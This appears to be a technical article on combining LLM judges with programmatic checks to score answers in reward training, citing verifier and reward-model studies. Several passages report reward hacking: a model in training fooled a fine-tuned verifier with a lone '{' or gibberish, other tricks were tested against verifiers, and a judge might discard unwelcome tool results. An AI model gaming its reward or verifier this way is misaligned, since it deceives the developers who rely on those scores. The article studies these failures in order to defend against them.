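| Code rejects verdicts that contradict the output | Up to the judge | Secured for the fields that code compares | Secured for the yes-or-no verdict, but not for the score | Retries, and less room to reject a faulty result |
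| A failed check caps or zeroes the score | Up to whoever writes the check | Secured | Secured for failures | A faulty check ruins a good answer's score |
| Code computes the whole score | Up to whoever writes the check | Secured | Secured | The score covers only what a program can test |

### Printing the comparison

In the poem example, the program prints only the word count:

```python
print(len(poem.split()))
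```

The judge then has to compare 321 with the minimum. A slightly longer program makes the interpreter do it:

```python
n = len(poem.split())
print(f"{n} words, minimum 350, long enough: {n >= 350}")
```

This prints `321 words, minimum 350, long enough: False`. Without the label, `False` could also mean that the poem is *not* too short. The count is useful too, because if the program printed 40 for a poem that fills a page, the judge could tell that most of the text was missing.

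The change takes almost no extra work, but the judge now has to write the minimum into the call and can get it wrong. For example, `n > 350` would reject a poem of exactly 350 words, though this kind of mistake is easy to find in the log. The software around the judge can also protect part of premise 2 by loading the poem into the variable, so that the judge can't drop a stanza while copying. Neither measure stops the judge from reading `False` correctly and still giving the poem an 8.

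### Checking the verdict against the output

The judge can also fill in fixed fields that repeat the tool output, which lets code compare them with the log:

```python
output  = {"words": 321, "long_enough": False}             # from the interpreter
verdict = {"words": 321, "long_enough": True, "score": 8}  # from the judge

verdict["words"] == output["words"]              # True: the count matches
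verdict["long_enough"] == output["long_enough"]  # False: the verdict contradicts the tool
```

The software discards this verdict and requests another. Because the count has its own field, the developer can also use the discarded verdicts to roughly estimate how often the judge misreads the output and how often it overrules the output.

This check doesn't tie the score to the other fields, so on its second attempt the judge could change `long_enough` to `False`, leave the score at 8, and pass. The check also forces the judge to repeat a result even when there is good reason to doubt it. It would help to add a field where the judge can report a faulty call, which would trigger a new call instead of a verdict.

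Two recent systems use structured verdicts, but they check only the format, so a wrong verdict in the right format would pass. The judge prompt in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) allows only a JSON object with one true-or-false value per criterion and no explanation. *RecurSE* (2026) requires exactly one readable YES or NO per criterion. It also forbids the judge from using the markers reserved for a second pass, in which a model grades the judge's work, so that the judge can't write that grade itself.

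### Capping or zeroing the score

To secure premise 4 for failures, code can combine the check with the judge's score. Let $q$ be the judge's score from 1 to 10 for everything that no program can test, and let $c$ be 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. The final score $S$ could follow either of these rules:

$$S = c\,q \qquad\text{or}\qquad S = \begin{cases} q & \text{if } c = 1\\ \min(q, 4) & \text{if } c = 0\end{cases}$$

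Suppose the judge gives two 321-word poems scores of 3 and 8. The first rule changes both scores to 0, and the second changes them to 3 and 4. With a cut-off of 6, both poems fail under either rule.

The cap keeps some of the judge's ranking, which can matter in training. If every poem in a GRPO group is too short and gets 0, the model learns nothing from that group. Gupta and Joshi describe a system, VeriGate, that uses a learned model to score individual reasoning steps only when every answer in a group has failed the main check. This avoided the reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) that occurred when the learned model supplied the reward by itself.

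*CARE* (2026) applies the multiplying rule to constraints meant to stop a model from exploiting its judge, so one violated constraint makes the whole reward zero. Multiplying secures premise 4 however the system obtains the 0 or 1, but a mistake in that value can erase a deserved reward or leave a violation unpenalized.

Other systems let a high score from the judge make up for a failed check. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict how an environment will respond to an AI agent's actions. The model's reward combines a judge's ratings with a program's pass or fail in a ratio of 9 to 1, both on a scale up to 25. If the ratio works as a weighted average, a failed check lowers the reward by 2.5 points, and the judge can offset that by rating the prediction 0.56 points higher on average on its five-point scales.

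*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines a rubric score, an overall quality score, and the share of programmed checks that an answer passes. This raised accuracy on precise instruction following by 19.4 points, to 53.8%, the largest gain among six categories.

A cap on the judge's score works best if the judge ignores the requirement that the program tests. The judge prompt in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) asks for a single score that covers helpfulness, depth, creativity and how well the answer meets the constraints. If code capped that score for short poems, the judge's own impression of length would still affect every poem that passed the program's check, and a judge that miscounted a passing 360-word poem could mark it down.

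The best evidence on hard gates comes from systems that filter a model's votes instead of a judge's scores. Gupta and Joshi describe one that takes a model's most common answer to a problem and uses Lean to decide whether training should reward it. Three models trained this way did about as well as when trained with the known correct answers. In another system, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a tool-based verifier accepted were correct. Giving all the accepted answers extra weight in the vote improved on plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding the answers the verifier rejected made training worse. A check that is too unreliable to use as a gate can still be useful as one consideration among several.

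### A preference score with separate checks

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, describe RewardAgent, which adds correctness checks to an ordinary reward model called ArmoRM. It works in three stages:

1. A language model, the router, reads the user's instruction and descriptions of the available checks, and picks those that apply.
2. The chosen checks run. For constraints such as length, a model extracts each constraint and writes a Python program that returns 1 or 0, and the check's score is the average. If a program crashes, the model receives the error message and repairs it. For facts, a model finds the claims on which two answers differ, gathers evidence from a search engine or its own memory, and scores each answer.
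3. Code adds the results to ArmoRM's score, with every weight set to 1.

For constraints, code reads each program's output, so premise 3 is secure. Premise 2 still depends on the models that choose and write the checks. In the factual check, a model also reads the evidence, so none of the three premises is secure.

Adding the scores doesn't guarantee premise 4 either. Suppose a poem scores 0.5 for meeting one of two constraints and 0.9 from the reward model, for a total of 1.4. A duller poem that scores 1 for meeting both constraints and 0.3 from the reward model has a total of 1.3, so it ranks lower.

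Peng and colleagues tested how often RewardAgent picked the better of two answers. Its overall accuracy was 72.5% with GPT-4o mini running the checks, compared with 56.5% for ArmoRM alone. They also replaced each check with a direct score from GPT-4o mini.

| Version | RM-Bench (chat) | JudgeBench (knowledge) | IFBench (constraints) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RewardAgent | 73.1% | 68.2% | 75.5% |
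| Direct score instead of the constraint check | 74.7% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Direct score instead of the factual check | 54.0% | 52.9% | 73.6% |
| Direct scores instead of both | 55.4% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Researchers choose the check | 76.7% | 70.1% | 77.5% |

On IFBench, having the model write and run a program was 15 points better than asking the same model for a score. This is good evidence for testing with code, though it doesn't separate the effect of reading from that of the other steps. IFBench also includes constraints on content and style, which programs can't test well.

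The last row shows how much poor routing reduced accuracy. The reduction was small for GPT-4o mini but large for a version built on Llama 3 8B, whose JudgeBench accuracy rose from 52.9% to 73.1% when the researchers chose the check. Using a search engine instead of the model's memory lowered overall accuracy from 72.5% to 70.3%, possibly because the search results contained irrelevant material.

Peng and colleagues also used the Llama version to choose training examples for another model, Zephyr-7B. When the examples came from Zephyr's own answers, Zephyr scored 58.2% on IFEval, compared with 52.7% when ArmoRM chose them. When the answers came from other models, the advantage shrank to 0.8 points, and Zephyr did slightly worse on CELLO, another test of instruction following.

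### Scores computed entirely by code

When code computes the whole score, premises 3 and 4 hold by construction, and premise 2 depends on whoever wrote the check. A model can write the check, provided that it does so in advance and someone tests it. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs that check proposed counterexamples to mathematical statements. One of the paper's authors then judged 177 proposals, 101 of which the programs had accepted. The audit traced no error to a faulty program. If the 101 accepted proposals were a random sample, program faults could still affect up to about 3% of accepted proposals.

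Model-written checks aren't always this good. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which a language model wrote tests to repair weak test suites, and 61.9% of its tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Even a carefully written rule can reject a correct answer because of its format. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers to mathematics problems without changing their meaning, so any rejection was a mistake. Four common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two were configurations of the same library, yet they disagreed on about half of the answers.

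Many of the errors came from trivial differences in formatting. Some checkers accepted an expression but rejected it with a period at the end. For one of them, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the false rejections. Xin's rewrites are not a sample of what models normally write, so these results don't show how often the checkers would make errors in training. *TinyV* (2025) examines models' actual answers and finds that words mixed in with the mathematics were the main cause of false rejections. Gupta and Joshi, citing *TinyV*, report that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

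Fixed rules can also enforce a bad choice without appeal. One of Xin's checkers accepts a number $x$ if it is close enough to the reference $y$:

$$|x-y| \le 10^{-4}\,|y|$$

This tolerance makes sense for rounded decimals. But when an integer is off by one, the left side is 1, so the checker accepts the error whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. Xin tried 1,287 such errors, and the checker rejected all 1,081 with references below 10,000 and accepted the other 206. A judge that saw 10,001 next to 10,000 might notice the difference, but under this rule it can't reject the answer. You et al. similarly criticize judges that follow predetermined decision rules because they can't adapt to new kinds of cases.

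### Rules compared with learned verifiers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often three rule-based checkers reject correct answers by a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. GPT-4o labelled which answers were correct, and its labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 1,000. The first four columns cover sets of mathematics problems.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
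|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

At least 98% of the answers these checkers accepted were correct. They rejected correct answers more often when the answers came from stronger models, so a checker that works well early in training may do worse later.

Learned verifiers vary more. Qwen2.5-7B, given the reference answer, also rejected 12% of correct answers on Skywork-OR1, and 97.9% of the answers it accepted were correct. These results are close to the Hugging Face checker's and far better than those of the earlier judge that accepted a third of wrong answers on MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

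They conclude that whether a verifier tends to wrongly accept or wrongly reject depends on what it checks and who built it. Rules that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while software tests mostly err by accepting incorrect code. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) adds that, during training, a strong learned verifier matters most when the answers are hard to check.

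Since answer checkers rarely accept wrong answers, a developer can make every acceptance final and send only the rejections to a learned model. Cai and colleagues call these reviews "appeals". Huang and colleagues tried this with two versions of a small DeepSeek model, one fine-tuned to verify answers, and used each to train Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns of figures come from their DeepScaleR test. The last column gives Qwen's best average score on six mathematics benchmarks, which was 41.0 before training.

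| Scoring method | Correct answers rejected | Accepted answers that were wrong | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 6.5% | 0.5% | 55.0 |
| Rule, with appeals to the original model | 3.2% | 1.4% | 57.3 |
| Rule, with appeals to the fine-tuned model | 2.7% | 1.7% | 55.6 |

The two appeal models looked almost equally good in the test but had very different effects in training. After about 450 steps, the model in training learned to get rewards from the fine-tuned verifier by writing a single symbol such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish, and its accuracy then collapsed. Accuracy did not collapse with appeals to the original model, although that model was also easy to fool in separate tests. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to exploit it.

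Appeals can also do harm without exploitation. Suppose Cai and colleagues' language model judge reviewed every answer their MATH-500 rule rejected, and made errors on those answers at the rates given earlier. The combination would accept 98% of correct answers but also 34% of wrong ones, cutting the difference between the two rates from 0.90 to 0.65. The real figures could be better or worse, because the answers a rule rejects aren't typical.

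A verifier that gives a verdict without written reasoning seems harder to exploit. Huang and colleagues tested xVerify-3B, which works this way, with tricks such as empty symbols, gibberish and reassuring prefixes. None of the six kinds of trick in their main comparison succeeded more than 1.1% of the time, compared with up to 35.0% for the fine-tuned verifier. When xVerify handled the appeals in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. These results support short, structured verdicts, but xVerify was also trained differently, and none of these verifiers had tools.

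### An accurate checker that trained badly

A small experiment posted on an online forum compared three ways of checking a model's answers to school mathematics problems. The first accepted a solution if the right number appeared anywhere in it, the second checked only the last number, and the third checked only the number inside a required pair of tags. Checking the last number had the highest F1, at 0.938, compared with 0.813 for accepting the number anywhere and 0.473 for using the tags.

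The experimenter then used each method as the reward to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 problems. A separate model judge marked the models' answers to 50 new problems. The untrained model got 23 right. The trained models got 23 with the any-number reward, 24 with the tag reward and 16 with the last-number reward, even though the last-number method had been the most accurate checker.

Chance could easily explain a gap of seven or eight problems, and the experiment included only one training run per method. The ranking also depended on how the model generated its answers. In this test, the model always chose the most probable next token, but when it sampled tokens at random, as in training, all three trained models beat the untrained one, and the last-number reward came second. The result is at most a warning that a more faithful checker may not be a better reward.

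### Choosing between a rule and discretion

A fixed rule works well when the tool is reliable and it is already clear how its output should be scored. The word count is a good example, because a developer can decide once how to treat dashes and hyphens, test the program on a few dozen poems, and then apply it to all of them. Letting a judge interpret the result would add little except chances to misread the count or excuse a short poem.

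Letting the judge overrule the tool helps when the judge can often tell that its tool call was wrong. A judge that writes a new test for every program will sometimes misspell a function's name or misunderstand the task, and a fixed rule would reject a correct program each time this happened. The judge can recognize some of these mistakes from the error message. But it has to be selective about overruling a fail, because the threshold given earlier for doing so rises steeply when the tool is accurate. Confidence in the code, which Xu, Ji and colleagues use to decide when a model should trust its tool, is only a partial guide.

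The direction of a check's errors suggests which results the judge should review. The judge should mostly review rejections from an answer checker and passes from a project's own software tests, perhaps by looking for an input that the tests missed.

A developer can also let the judge decide whether a tool call is valid, but not what score follows from it. If the judge suspects that the program it wrote was faulty, it can discard the result, give a reason and write another program. Once it accepts a call, code applies the result. The judge could still keep discarding results until it gets one it favors, so the developer should limit the number of attempts and log the discarded results. The developer can then alter a tool output, as Li and colleagues did with Themis, to test whether the judge discards unwelcome results more often than welcome ones.
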